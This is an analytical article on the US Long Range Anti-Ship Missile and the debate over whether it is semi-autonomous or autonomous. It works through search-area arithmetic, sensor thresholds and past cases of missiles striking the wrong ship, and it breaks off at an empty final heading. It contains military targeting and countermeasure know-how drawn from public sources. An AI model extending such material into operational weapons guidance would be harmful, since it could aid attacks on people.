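# The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

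## What is LRASM, and why was it built to fly without GPS or a data link?

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, is an American cruise missile for attacking warships. Lockheed Martin makes it for the US Navy and Air Force, which designate it the AGM-158C. An aircraft releases it far from the target. The missile flies below the speed of sound, and its shape makes it hard for radar to detect. It uses its own sensors to find and hit one particular ship, and can do this after losing GPS and all contact with the people who launched it.

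The Pentagon calls the missile semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target. Critics answer that a missile that searches for and recognises its target on its own is already autonomous. LRASM is in service and is documented in public budget papers and test reports going back to 2009, whereas many of the weapons in such debates are hypothetical or secret.

### The missile and its range

LRASM is Lockheed Martin's anti-ship version of its JASSM-ER (Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, Extended Range), which American aircraft use against targets on land. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, LRASM weighs 2,400 pounds and has the same 1,000-pound warhead and jam-resistant GPS guidance as JASSM-ER. The main additions are sensors from BAE Systems and software that uses them to pick out a ship.

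The services' requirement at the end of 2021 was 629 missiles, at an average of about $3.6 million each, according to the Department of the Navy's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Increment 1 (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile)* (2021). A B-1 bomber carries 24 of them and a Navy F/A-18E/F fighter carries four. Newdick (2026) reported in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* that the Air Force is now fitting the missile to the B-52 as well, so all three of its bomber types will have it. BAE has a contract to supply sensors through 2028, and Bahtic (2026) wrote in *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* that the programme began at low volume and will grow significantly from 2026.

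Published figures for the missile's range conflict. The National Interest's *If A Warship Sees This Coming Its Dead* reports that Lockheed Martin's developers put it at 200 nautical miles (370 km) or more. *Lockheed Martin secures $14.2M for LRASM missile production*, from the trade site Defence Blog, gives about 300 nautical miles (555 km). In Defense Media Network's *LRASM*, the military writer John Gresham gives 620 miles (1,000 km), a figure he takes from JASSM-ER.

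The lowest number is only a minimum, so it is compatible with both of the others, but those two can hardly both be right for the same missile. The highest seems the least reliable. The Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*, the Pentagon's budget book, lists a range of a little over 575 miles (925 km) for JASSM-ER, the missile LRASM is based on, and LRASM has to fit additional sensors into the same airframe. The Navy keeps the actual performance figures in a classified annex. The exact range matters less for the question of autonomy, because even at 200 nautical miles the target is far over the horizon.

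### Hitting a ship beyond the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the surface of the sea curves away beneath them. For a radar *h* metres above the water, the horizon is about 4.1 × √*h* kilometres away, and the height of the target extends the detection range by the same formula. A radar 25 metres up a ship's mast can therefore detect the top of another ship 25 metres high at up to about 4.1 × (5 + 5) = 41 kilometres. LRASM's lowest published range is nine times that distance.

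Flying higher extends an aircraft's radar horizon, to about 410 km at 10,000 metres. But any ship in the aircraft's line of sight also has a line of sight to the aircraft. A warship with modern air defences may detect the aircraft and shoot it down, so a crew that wants to stay out of reach usually has to fire at a ship it cannot see.

So something else, such as a patrol aircraft, satellite or submarine, has to find the ship, identify it and report its position. The launching crew loads the target's position and identity, called the *cue*, into the missile. Once in flight, the missile can receive new reports only over a *data link*, a radio connection that can also carry new orders. Near the end of the flight, the missile switches to its *seeker*, the sensors and software it uses to find the target and home in on it.

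Unlike a building, a ship can move after its position is reported, so the cue starts to go out of date as soon as it is sent. Suppose the missile flies at 900 km/h and the target can make 30 knots, or about 55 km/h. A shot from 370 km takes 25 minutes, and in that time the ship can move 23 km in any direction. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 1,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greater London. This circle is called the *area of uncertainty*. If the cue was already half an hour old at launch, the radius grows to 50 km and the area to about 8,000 square kilometres, because area rises with the square of the elapsed time. Knowing the ship's course and speed reduces the area, as long as the ship doesn't change them.

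An enemy can attack this chain at several points. Fighters or long-range missiles can drive off the patrol aircraft, which leaves the crew with an old cue or none. Jamming the data link cuts the missile off from updates, so the area of uncertainty keeps growing until the seeker finds something. Jamming GPS forces the missile to fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the missile's own measured motion and becomes less accurate over time. The error in the missile's position then adds to the error in the target's. The military calls a place where an enemy jams or blocks GPS, radio links or surveillance a *denied environment*.

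American planners worried that a war at sea against a capable opponent would take place in just such an environment. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk technology, wrote in *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) that crews might have to fire several missiles or rely on radar aircraft and GPS satellites to hit a particular warship from a safe distance, and that these resources "may not always be available".

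One remedy is to give the missile a seeker that can search the larger area. But a larger area is likely to contain more ships, and some of them will be tankers, fishing boats or neutral warships. A missile that gets less information from outside therefore also has to be able to tell one ship from another.

### From Harpoon to LRASM

The Navy's existing weapon, the Harpoon, was built for a much easier task. The Navy commissioned it after Soviet-made Styx missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and by 1977 it was the fleet's basic anti-ship missile, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Harpoon*, a page from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes the missile as flying low over the water under mid-course guidance and then switching on a radar seeker.

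Its published range is a little over 67 nautical miles (124 km). By the arithmetic above, a target can travel less than 8 km during such a flight, so the area of uncertainty is about 180 square kilometres, a ninth of what LRASM faces at 370 km. A fairly crude seeker is often good enough for an area that small, but not always. Gresham writes in Defense Media Network that during the Cold War anti-ship missiles more than once missed their targets or were diverted by decoys and went on to hit other vessels.

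By the late 2000s, Harpoon's short range was the bigger problem. Gresham calls the remaining stock elderly and obsolete, and ranks the missile behind newer Russian designs such as the P-800 Oniks. In March 2014, a Navy official quoted in a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News still called Harpoon's ability against moving targets "formidable", but acknowledged that future threats would require more. These assessments are compatible because Harpoon could still hit a ship, but only if launched from within 124 km, which was becoming increasingly difficult against a fleet with long-range air defences.

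In 2008 the US Pacific Fleet filed an urgent request for a better anti-ship weapon, and the Navy took the problem to DARPA. This was unusual because DARPA usually works on technology that has yet to be developed, and the Navy wanted a weapon it could field quickly. *Lockheed Snags DARPA Anti-Ship Missile Award* (2009) traces the request to concern about a new Chinese anti-ship system, which meant American ships needed to strike from well outside an enemy's range. Nine proposals came in, and Lockheed Martin won one of the first two study awards. The Office of Naval Research, which funds the Navy's science, joined DARPA in the programme.

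LRASM began as two missiles, and Lockheed Martin (2011) announced contracts worth $218 million to demonstrate both. The contract for LRASM-A, the stealthy, air-launched descendant of JASSM-ER, was worth $60.3 million. The remaining sum, nearly $158 million, was for LRASM-B, a high-speed missile for launch from ships. Gresham describes LRASM-B as hypersonic, which normally means at least five times the speed of sound. Other accounts say it was only supersonic, and Naval Technology compares it to the ramjet-powered Indo-Russian BrahMos. DARPA dropped LRASM-B in January 2012 because of its cost and technical risk.

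The choice to drop LRASM-B affected autonomy, although nobody seems to have made it for that reason. A faster missile gives the target less time to move from its last reported position. At three times the speed of sound, a missile would cover 370 km in about seven minutes, and the target could move only 6 or 7 km in that time. The area of uncertainty would be smaller than Harpoon's. Without LRASM-B, DARPA had only the slow design, which survives by being hard to detect and depends far more on what its seeker can find and recognise.

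DARPA's budget request for the following year, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), lists "organic wide area target discrimination in a network denied environment" among the programme's goals. "Organic" means that the missile carries the ability on board, and "discrimination" means telling ships apart. The same entry calls for precise navigation "with GPS denial" and for sensors that can identify a target in dense shipping.

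Flight tests followed in 2013, and the demonstration became a formal Navy programme in February 2014, according to DARPA's programme page, *LRASM*. A Pentagon memorandum of 3 February put the programme on an accelerated schedule under an office shared by DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force. The Navy explained in its budget papers that the fleet had asked for a long-range anti-ship missile by 2018. It cited the same urgency when it chose Lockheed Martin without a competition.

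In 2009 the missile had to fit the vertical launch cells of cruisers and destroyers, but under the 2014 programme it would be launched only from aircraft, the B-1 and the F/A-18. The Navy also regarded it as an interim weapon to use until it chose a long-term successor.

### Less dependence, which is not independence

In the 2013 announcement, DARPA said it wanted the missile to have "reduced dependence on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) platforms, network links and GPS navigation". ISR platforms are the patrol aircraft, satellites and other surveillance systems that supply the target cue. The Navy kept almost the same wording in NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* and added that the guidance software lets the missile work from "less-precise target cueing data". By the Navy's description, the missile still starts from a cue, but that cue can be less precise.

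According to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, DOT&E's official review of the programme in fiscal year 2024, LRASM normally uses GPS to reach an initial point and only then uses its own sensors to locate and identify the target. Secondhand accounts tend to drop the word "reduced" when they describe the missile's reliance on GPS and data links. Naval Technology writes that it "does not need to rely on" GPS or satellite data links, and Defence Blog describes it as operating independently of outside intelligence, communications and GPS.

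The upgrades also suggest that the Navy did not want a weapon that needed nobody after launch. The Department of the Navy described LRASM 1.1, the second version, as focused primarily on better communications, along with survivability and the replacement of ageing parts. The next version, C-3, adds a link that works beyond the line of sight, so that people could reach the missile at much greater distances.

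Still, the loose version is partly true. DARPA's budget entry listed loss of the network and of GPS as conditions the design had to handle, so flying with neither was part of the specification from early on. Someone asking about human control has more reason to care about how the missile flies when its links fail than about how it flies on an ordinary day, because once they fail nobody can correct the missile or call it back.

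*Lockheed Snags DARPA Anti-Ship Missile Award* quotes Rob McHenry, who managed the programme at DARPA in 2009, as saying that at the end of such a flight the missile must be able to "independently detect and validate the target that it was shot at". His wording implies that someone picked out a ship before launch. But that person provides only a cue, which may be rough and half an hour old. When the missile arrives, there may be several ships in the area and no working data link. Software then determines which ship matches the cue, so it is unclear whether the person or the software chooses the target.

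## What does the missile do by itself between launch and impact?

By 2015 Lockheed Martin had released an animated video of an LRASM attack, with on-screen labels showing what the missiles do at each stage. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, describes the video scene by scene in his book *Army of None* (2018). Mark Gubrud (2015), who wants weapons like LRASM banned, gives a shorter description of the video in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their accounts of the video agree, though they disagree about what to call the missile.

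The video is an advertisement that shows how Lockheed Martin intends the missile to work, but it can't prove that the missile works that way against a real fleet. The missiles in it also differ from the version the Navy first put into service. Two of the three launch from a destroyer, whereas the Navy's programme launches LRASM only from aircraft. The video's missiles also switch to satellite communications in mid-flight, but the real missile gets a link beyond the line of sight only with the C-3 version, which the Navy planned to have ready in the summer of 2026, according to DOT&E. Earlier versions presumably lose contact, even without jamming, whenever no friendly aircraft or ship with the right radio is in the missile's line of sight.

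### Launch and the data link

In the opening scene, a satellite finds a group of enemy warships and relays their position to an American destroyer. A sailor looks at the ships on a console and presses a button to launch two missiles. The on-screen text gives their target as the cruiser in the group. An F/A-18 then fires a third missile at one of the group's destroyers.

People therefore use satellite information to assign each missile a particular ship before launch. Lockheed Martin has changed its wording several times, and its *LRASM Media Kit* now describes the missile as built to engage "pre-determined targets".

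People can still communicate with the missiles during the first part of the flight. The video shows a line-of-sight data link to the destroyer and then the satellite connection. The link on the real missile is an L-band radio from ViaSat, according to Hughes (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LRASM Scores in Second Shot* reports that in the second air-launched test, the B-1B bomber used the link to send the missile new target information before the missile switched to its own guidance.

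On the 25-minute flight worked out earlier, such an update arriving ten minutes before impact would reduce the radius of the area of uncertainty from 23 km to about 9 km, and the area to roughly a sixth of its original size.

In the video, the updates stop when the missiles enter an area labeled a "communications and GPS-denied environment". After that, nobody can redirect the missiles, though Gubrud notes that they may still be in contact with each other.

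### Waypoints and unexpected threats

The missile flies from one waypoint to the next along a route that people planned in advance, as cruise missiles have long done. Artie Mabbett, who managed the programme at DARPA, described LRASM as "a basic waypoint-following cruise missile" with "brains" added.

When GPS fails, the missile relies on inertial navigation, and small errors in its accelerometers and gyroscopes add up. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error that at first grows as about ½*bt*², where *t* is the time since the last correction. If the accelerometer is off by one ten-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the computed position is wrong by about a kilometre after 25 minutes.

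LRASM's actual drift is not public. Its GPS receiver resists jamming, so the error may start to build up only late in the flight. Even a kilometre of error is small compared with the 23 km the target could have moved in the same time. By this rough estimate, losing GPS harms the attack much less than losing reports of the ship's position.

Then a large red bubble appears across the missiles' path. It represents a "pop-up threat", an air defence that the route's planners did not know about. The label changes to "autonomous routing" and the missiles fly around the bubble. A second bubble appears and they change course again.

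The video doesn't explain how the missiles detect these threats. They most likely use the sensor that later finds the ships, since it picks up radar signals and most air defences depend on radar. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype is Three-for-Three on Successful Flight Tests* (2015) reports that the third test flight evaluated "obstacle avoidance". This is a related ability, but avoiding an obstacle in a known place is easier than avoiding an enemy radar that switches on without warning.

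Here the missile chooses its path with no person involved. In the video, the missiles change their route to the enemy group but never change which ship they are after. The detour still affects the search somewhat, because an extra 50 km takes a little over three minutes at 900 km/h, and the target can move another 3 km in that time.

### From five objects to one ship

As the missiles approach the target area, the video switches to what one of them detects, shown as five dots labelled ID:71, ID:56, ID:44, ID:24 and ID:19. The missile begins to reduce the area of uncertainty with its own sensors, and a ring around all five dots shrinks until it encloses only 44, 24 and 19.

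Scharre points out that the video doesn't specify how this happens. The software might rule out objects that are in places the cruiser could not have reached, or whose signals don't match a warship's.

The missile then scans the three remaining objects to classify its target. The words "criteria match" and "target classified" appear beside ID:24. The software has identified this object as the cruiser the sailor fired at.

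On the real missile, a passive radio-frequency sensor from BAE Systems does the early part of this work. "Passive" means that it only receives signals, so it doesn't reveal the missile by transmitting. It mainly picks up the ships' own radar. DSIAC's *Anti-ship Cruise Missile Tracks Target’s Radar Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes it as constantly looking for radar signals.

The missile can often detect a ship's radar before that radar can detect the missile, because the radar signal has to travel only one way to reach the missile but must return to the ship as an echo. Doubling the distance cuts the signal at the missile to a quarter and the echo at the ship to a sixteenth. LRASM's shape weakens the echo further. However, the sensor can detect little or nothing from a ship that has switched off its radar and radios.

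A received signal by itself gives a direction but no distance. The standard solution is to take a second reading further along the flight path and find where the two lines of direction cross. If a ship is 100 km off to one side, its direction shifts by about six degrees while the missile flies 10 km. If the ship is dead ahead, the direction hardly changes, so the missile would have to fly at an angle to it for a while. BAE has not published LRASM's method, but BAE Systems (2013) confirmed that the sensor calculates "precise target locations" and passes them to the missile's control unit.

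Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build sensor fusion anti-ship missile* (2024) refers to the missile's "on-board radar", which would suggest that it transmits while it searches. But Hughes calls the long-range sensor passive, which fits better with a missile designed to stay hidden. The confusion may come from the missile's radar altimeter, which measures its height above the water.

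The other main sensor is an imaging infrared seeker, which forms a picture from heat. Unlike the first sensor, which responds to a ship's electronics, it responds to the ship's shape, so it can see a ship whose radar is off. Gresham describes it as having automatic scene and target matching, in which software compares the live picture with stored data.

Official and company sources disagree about which of the two sensors identifies the ship. Lockheed Martin (2012) said that the radio-frequency sensor detects ships in the area and that the optical seeker provides "positive target identification". In its report for fiscal year 2017, DOT&E said that the radio-frequency sensor "identifies and locates the target ship", that the missile then homes on that ship, and that the infrared seeker takes over once it is close enough to track the ship. BAE also said that the radio-frequency sensor identifies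 targets.

The design may have changed between the prototype and the production missile, or both sensors may contribute. DOT&E's account is later and describes the weapon the Navy was buying, so it deserves more weight. If DOT&E is right, the missile chooses a ship based on radio emissions before it has an image of the ship.

Gubrud describes what "criteria match" probably involves. The missile's antenna collects radar signals and its lens focuses infrared light onto a detector. Both readings vary with the angle of view, and weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade them. The software compares the readings with a database and computes a score, and an object matches if its score exceeds a threshold. The designers can set the threshold high, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never attack.

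Gubrud inferred this from general engineering, without access to LRASM's software. But it is hard to see how a system that recognises ships from noisy signals could avoid using such a threshold, and therefore making some errors. DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 report supports his point about stored data, since it mentions a "threat target library" that the Navy is improving for C-3. So people write the criteria beforehand, and the missile applies them to objects that no person has looked at through its sensors.

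All of this happens on board. Lockheed Martin flew the sensors on a business jet in 2012 and reported that the target-processing software ran in real time on the missile's own electronics.

### The descent and the aim point

Once the target is classified, the three missiles drop to just above the waves. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the same flight profile for the real missile, which flies at medium altitude and then descends to avoid the ship's defences.

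The horizon formula from the previous section explains the order. If medium altitude means 3,000 metres and the target's radar is 25 metres above the water, the missile has a line of sight to that radar from about 245 km away. At a height of 10 metres, the distance shrinks to about 33 km. The same limit applies to the ship's radar, so the crew has at most a little over two minutes to react to a missile flying at that height at 900 km/h.

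When the missile flies low, it also loses most of its view of the ships. That would explain why the missiles in the video classify their targets from higher up and then scan the ships again on the final approach to confirm. The enemy ships open fire too late, and two of them are hit. Gubrud adds that the missile plans its final approach itself to defeat the ships' anti-missile systems.

The first air-launched test, in August 2013, followed much the same order. Lockheed Martin (2013) reported that the missile flew through its planned waypoints, switched to "autonomous guidance" and headed for the target using its own sensor. It then descended, "positively identified" the target and hit it. The identification therefore came after the descent, where the video shows only the final check.

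Finally, the infrared seeker steers the missile to a particular spot on the ship. DOT&E calls this the "selected aimpoint" but doesn't say who selects it. Accounts of the test flights suggest that planners specify the spot before launch and the seeker then finds it on the ship. Gresham reports that the first missile struck within several feet of the "programmed impact point", just below the target's simulated bridge, and Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the second hit the "planned impact point".

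### Who does what

The table shows this division of work in an attack where the missile has lost its data link. The last column is based on the video and the official descriptions, and nobody outside the programme can check it against the software.

| Function | Who or what acts | On what information | What the missile has no option to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | People plan the route and the missile flies it | GPS, or inertial navigation if GPS fails | Set out for a destination of its own |
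| Rerouting | The missile | Threats it detects on the way | Use the detour to go after other ships |
| Detection | The missile, mainly with its radio-frequency sensor | Ships' radio emissions, in an area that depends on the cue | Ask a person what an object is |
| Classification | The missile's software | Sensor readings and stored criteria | Change the criteria |
| Choice of aim point | Apparently people, before launch; the infrared seeker then finds the spot | Planning data and the infrared picture | Not clear from public sources |
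| Choice of target | A person, at or before launch | Satellite or other reports about the enemy ships | Swap the assigned ship for another |

Scharre and Gubrud disagree about two rows of this table, classification and choice of target. The sailor chose "the cruiser", and the software later identified ID:24 as the cruiser. Scharre regards that identification as confirming the sailor's choice, while Gubrud regards it as a separate decision.

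Most of the evidence that could help settle this is secret, although the sensors and their general jobs are public. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) puts performance information in a classified annex, and DOT&E did the same in 2017 with the details of a problem in modelling the radio-frequency sensor's performance. Warrior Maven's *Lockheed Navy Test Ship Deck Firing Tech for New LRASM* cites developers as saying that some of the guidance and seeker technology is also secret. Public descriptions leave out what the criteria are, how high the threshold is and how much weight each sensor gets.

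They also don't cover what happens when the search fails. In the video, exactly one object matches. At sea, there might be two matches, or none because the cruiser has left the area or switched off its radar. The missile could then keep searching until its fuel runs out, crash harmlessly into the water, or attack whichever ship scores highest. Crashing into the water would keep it from attacking anything other than the cruiser the sailor chose, while attacking the highest-scoring ship may mean hitting one that nobody chose.

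## How surely can it tell the chosen ship from others?

LRASM's target keeps moving during the flight, so the missile has to search for it on arrival and may find several ships. How often it picks the wrong one is secret. But the size of the search area can be worked out with simple arithmetic, and other anti-ship missiles have hit the wrong ship often enough to show how the mistake happens.

### The size of the search area

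The search area is the area of uncertainty, a circle with the radius

*r* = *e* + *v* × (*a* + *t*)

where *e* is the error in the reported position, *v* is the ship's speed, *a* is the age of the cue at launch and *t* is the missile's flight time. The area is π*r*². The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) published the same rule in an article about finding targets beyond the horizon with a drone. In that example the first report alone could be wrong by 100 miles.

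The calculations use nautical miles (1.85 km each) and knots (nautical miles per hour). The table assumes a 30-knot ship, a 530-knot missile and a report with no error.

| Distance flown | Flight time | Search area, fresh cue | Search area, cue 30 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 nautical miles | 23 minutes | radius 11 nautical miles, 400 square nautical miles | radius 26, area 2,200 |
| 500 nautical miles | 57 minutes | radius 28, area 2,500 | radius 43, area 5,900 |

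The half-hour delay adds 15 nautical miles to the search radius at either distance, so the search area grows more than fivefold for the shorter shot and a little more than doubles for the longer one. A 5-nautical-mile error in the reported position also doubles the area for a 200-mile shot with a fresh cue, to about 840 square nautical miles.

These circles are worst cases. A ship reaches the edge only if it sails straight at full speed from the moment someone reports it, and a ship that patrols back and forth stays much closer to the middle. The 500-mile shot may also be beyond LRASM's range.

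Searching uses fuel, which was a problem for the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), a long-range weapon of the 1980s that the Navy later converted to attack targets on land. In *Outlaw Shark*, the retired officer Jerry Holland describes a December 1976 test in which the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target, then another 173 in a search pattern, and found the ship 240 nautical miles from the launch point. *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, puts TASM's effective range at about 250 nautical miles because of the search, although the missile had fuel for 450. LRASM can probably search with less flying because its radio-frequency sensor can detect a ship's radar from far away.

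### Where to set the threshold

The threshold that Gubrud described is the score an object needs to count as the target. If it is too low, the missile will sometimes accept a tanker, and if it is too high, the missile will sometimes reject the right ship because of rain or an awkward viewing angle.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the search area holds the target and nine other ships, and that each of the nine has a 1% chance of being mistaken for the target. The chance that none of them is mistaken for it is 0.99⁹, or about 91.4%, which leaves an 8.6% chance that at least one is. If a stricter threshold cuts each ship's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one such error falls to about 0.9%.

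The stricter threshold also makes the missile reject the right ship more often. Suppose wrong ships score 50 on average and the right ship 80, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 73 then gives the 1% false-match rate, and the missile rejects the right ship one time in four. For the 0.1% rate, the threshold must rise to 81, and the missile rejects the right ship more than half the time. Better sensors would ease this tradeoff by widening the gap between the two sets of scores. If the right ship scored 100 on average, the threshold of 81 would reject it only about 3% of the time.

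A navy can make up for some of the misses by firing more missiles. With four missiles at the strict threshold, the chance that at least one accepts the right ship is about 92%, against 75% for a single missile at the loose threshold. The chance that at least one accepts a wrong ship is about 3.5%, against 8.6%. But the four-missile figures assume that the missiles' errors are independent. Four LRASMs carry the same software and stored data and observe the same ships in the same weather, so if one misidentifies a ship, the others may well do so too.

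A larger search area also raises the risk of a false match, even if the software is equally good. Nine ships in 2,500 square nautical miles is about one per 280 square nautical miles. At that density, the 200-mile shot with a fresh cue would have only one or two other ships in its search area, and the chance of a false match at the loose threshold would be about 1.4%. The 500-mile shot with the old cue would have 21 other ships in its 5,900 square nautical miles, and the chance would be 19%.

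Some of the other ships usually resemble the target more than the rest do, which the calculations so far ignore. A sister ship of the same class has the same outline and the same model of radar, so its score would also be close to 80. If one of the nine ships is a sister ship, the chance that some wrong ship passes the loose threshold rises from 8.6% to about 77%.

If the missile examines every ship and attacks the one with the highest score above the threshold, it usually attacks the right ship, even when a wrong one also passes. With nine ordinary ships and the loose threshold, such a missile would attack a wrong one in about 3% of shots. A missile that attacks the first match it finds would attack wrong ships more often, because it may find the tanker before the cruiser.

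### When the chosen ship is gone

If the target is not in the search area, every match is an error. In the same example, the chance of attacking a wrong ship rises from about 3% to the full 8.6%, because the right ship is not there to outscore the others. If the software had no threshold and took the best match, the missile would attack a wrong ship every time.

The circle should contain the target if the numbers used to calculate it are right. But the ship may be faster than the planners assumed, the original report may have mistaken another vessel for it, or another missile may have already sunk it. The radio-frequency sensor also cannot detect a cruiser that has stopped transmitting, even if the cruiser has not moved.

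The reliability of a match therefore depends on the cue. In this example, about one attack in 20 hits the wrong ship if the target is in the area for 95 shots out of 100. With the same sensors and threshold, that rises to about one in seven if the target is there for only half the shots.

Taiwan's navy had an accident of this kind on 1 July 2016. During a drill in port, a crewman on a patrol vessel switched the firing system from simulation to combat mode and launched a live Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. Defense News (2016) reported that the crewman had given it a simulated target 40 nautical miles to the north-west, so no real ship was the intended target. The missile flew about 75 km and hit a 60-ton trawler, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016), killing the skipper. An unnamed defence ministry source told Defense News that he was surprised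 the missile had hit a carbon-fibre boat that reflects so little radar.

A person caused the accident by launching the missile, but once it was in the air, its seeker apparently had no way to reject a fishing boat. A trawler has neither the radars nor the outline of a warship, so LRASM's stored criteria should keep the missile from hitting one, but only if it also aborts its attack when nothing matches.

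### Merchant ships in the way

Most anti-ship missiles of the past century found their targets with radar that transmits a signal and detects its echoes. A large ship gives a strong echo whether it is a carrier or a freighter.

The best-documented error of this sort is the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores for the British in the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet missile at the British fleet. Brooks, who had served on the ship as an officer, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, official reports and witnesses' memories in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (2022).

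In that account, the pilots saw two large ships on radar behind a smaller one and chose the largest, probably the carrier HMS *Hermes*. The missiles flew most of the way on inertial guidance and switched on their radar seekers for about the last five miles. The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* had fired chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that look like a ship to a seeker. The missiles probably locked on to the chaff briefly, flew through it and had to search again. *Hermes* had turned her narrow bow towards the missiles. The *Atlantic Conveyor*, following an order from *Hermes* that Brooks thinks was garbled, was turning side-on and so gave a bigger radar echo. At least one missile locked on to her as the larger target. The attack killed twelve people and destroyed the ship.

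Accounts differ on what the pilots were aiming at. Schulte, an American naval officer, names *Ambuscade* as the target in the thesis *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994), while a minister told the British parliament only that the pilots had fired at the carrier group (Hansard, 1983). But the minister and Brooks agree that the missiles failed to find a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which lay at the edge of their search area.

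A similar mistake happened in peacetime with the Harpoon, which LRASM was built to improve on. In December 1988, during an exercise off Hawaii, an American F/A-18 fired a Harpoon without an explosive warhead at a target ship. The missile hit the Indian freighter *Jagvivek* instead and killed a crewman. The pilot had fired from too far away to see either ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) quotes a Navy statement that the missile had flown close enough to the freighter's path "to guide on it instead of the original target". The Navy said the freighter was in a closed area. Its captain said he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that the range told him 40 minutes before the hit that he was clear.

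Two later cases involve the Chinese-designed C-802. In July 2006 Hezbollah fired at the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Lebanon, hitting it with one missile and a small Cambodian-flagged merchant ship with another. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), the missile that hit the merchant ship was probably the first, fired high to distract the corvette's defences. Admiralty Trilogy's *Hanit Analysis* instead describes it as the second, which missed the corvette and locked on to the merchant ship. In May 2020 the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* fired a Noor, Iran's name for the C-802, at a practice target. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) reports that the missile hit the support ship *Konarak*, which had released the target and stayed too close, killing 19 sailors.

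LRASM's sensors should help most with mistakes like these. A container ship does not transmit the signals of a carrier's air-search radar, and it has a different shape in the infrared. Chaff should also work less well, since the missile sends out no radar pulses for it to reflect. Other decoys could still work, such as transmitters that imitate a ship's radar and flares that imitate its heat.

Requiring both sensors to identify the ship could greatly reduce false matches. Suppose each sensor wrongly accepts a freighter 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both would accept the same freighter once in 10,000 times, and the chance of a false match among nine ships would drop from 8.6% to 0.09%. The missile would also reject the right ship more often, because if each sensor accepts it 90% of the time, both accept it 81% of the time. However, if the infrared seeker only tracks a ship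 that the other sensor has already identified, as DOT&E's 2017 account suggests, there is no second check and these combined rates don't apply.

Recognising the target does not always prevent a missile from hitting another ship. In the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, Syrian missile boats hid behind large merchant ships and came out only to fire. Schulte counts five hits from eight Israeli missiles in one battle off Latakia, including two on merchant ships. In another, off Tartus, two missiles hit and sank a Soviet merchant ship. LRASM's modern seeker might tell the boat from the freighter, but the missile could still hit the freighter in between because it approaches just above the waves.

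### The wrong warship

Telling a cruiser from a freighter is easier than telling it from the other warships around it. Naval Gazing reports a 1980s simulation of attacks with 139 TASMs, in which 17 hit their target, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships and 61 hit nothing. About one in five of the missiles that hit a ship hit their target. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the original target.

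The post does not describe how the simulation worked, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. But a study from the same period at RAND, an American research institute, had similar results. *Air-launched missile attacks on ships* (Nyland, 1979) modelled attacks in which the identity of each ship was uncertain, and its results suggested that this uncertainty limited the missiles more than the ships' defences did.

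The blog post describes the simulated result as not bad at all, because half of the missiles hit an enemy ship. That is a fair view if the aim is to damage a fleet. But if the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected one ship, the 53 hits on other enemy ships are failures too.

TASM also had a passive sensor, a receiver for the target's radar signals. Naval Gazing mentions some reports that the designers had set it permanently to a radar found on only two Soviet helicopter carriers. If so, it could not pick out any other ship. LRASM's threat library can presumably hold many more ships, but the missile can still recognise only what people have measured and stored.

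A missile carrying data on individual ships' radar signals could in principle tell a cruiser from its sister ship. Holland describes a programme called hull-to-emitter correlation, already under way in the 1970s, in which American patrol aircraft, ships and submarines measured the minute differences between individual radars so that analysts could link a signal to one particular ship. There is no public evidence on whether LRASM can distinguish sister ships this way. An infrared picture would add little, because sister ships have the same shape.

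A ship that keeps its radars off is harder to deal with. Naval Gazing notes that ships tend to switch on their radars when they detect incoming missiles, which would have helped TASM. LRASM is harder to detect, so a crew has less reason to turn its radars on in time. A warship can also run only a navigation radar of the kind that merchant ships use. The infrared seeker can still detect a ship that is emitting nothing, but the missile first has to be guided close enough.

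False targets are a smaller danger to bystanders. When American aircraft attacked Libyan patrol boats in 1986, three of six Harpoons missed, and Schulte reports that they were believed to have been aimed at "phantom targets" created to draw fire. If an infrared seeker detects no ship where one should be, that is a good reason to reject the target, but the missile would still be wasted unless it could find the real ship.

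However much the seeker improves, it can't be relied on to correct a person who has picked the wrong ship. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the American frigate USS *Stark* for an Iranian warship and fired two Exocets. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. A missile carrying a stored description of an Iranian frigate might have rejected the *Stark*, because its radars and outline would not have matched. But if the pilot had taken the description from the ship on his screen, it would have matched the *Stark* closely.

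## What have tests and service shown?

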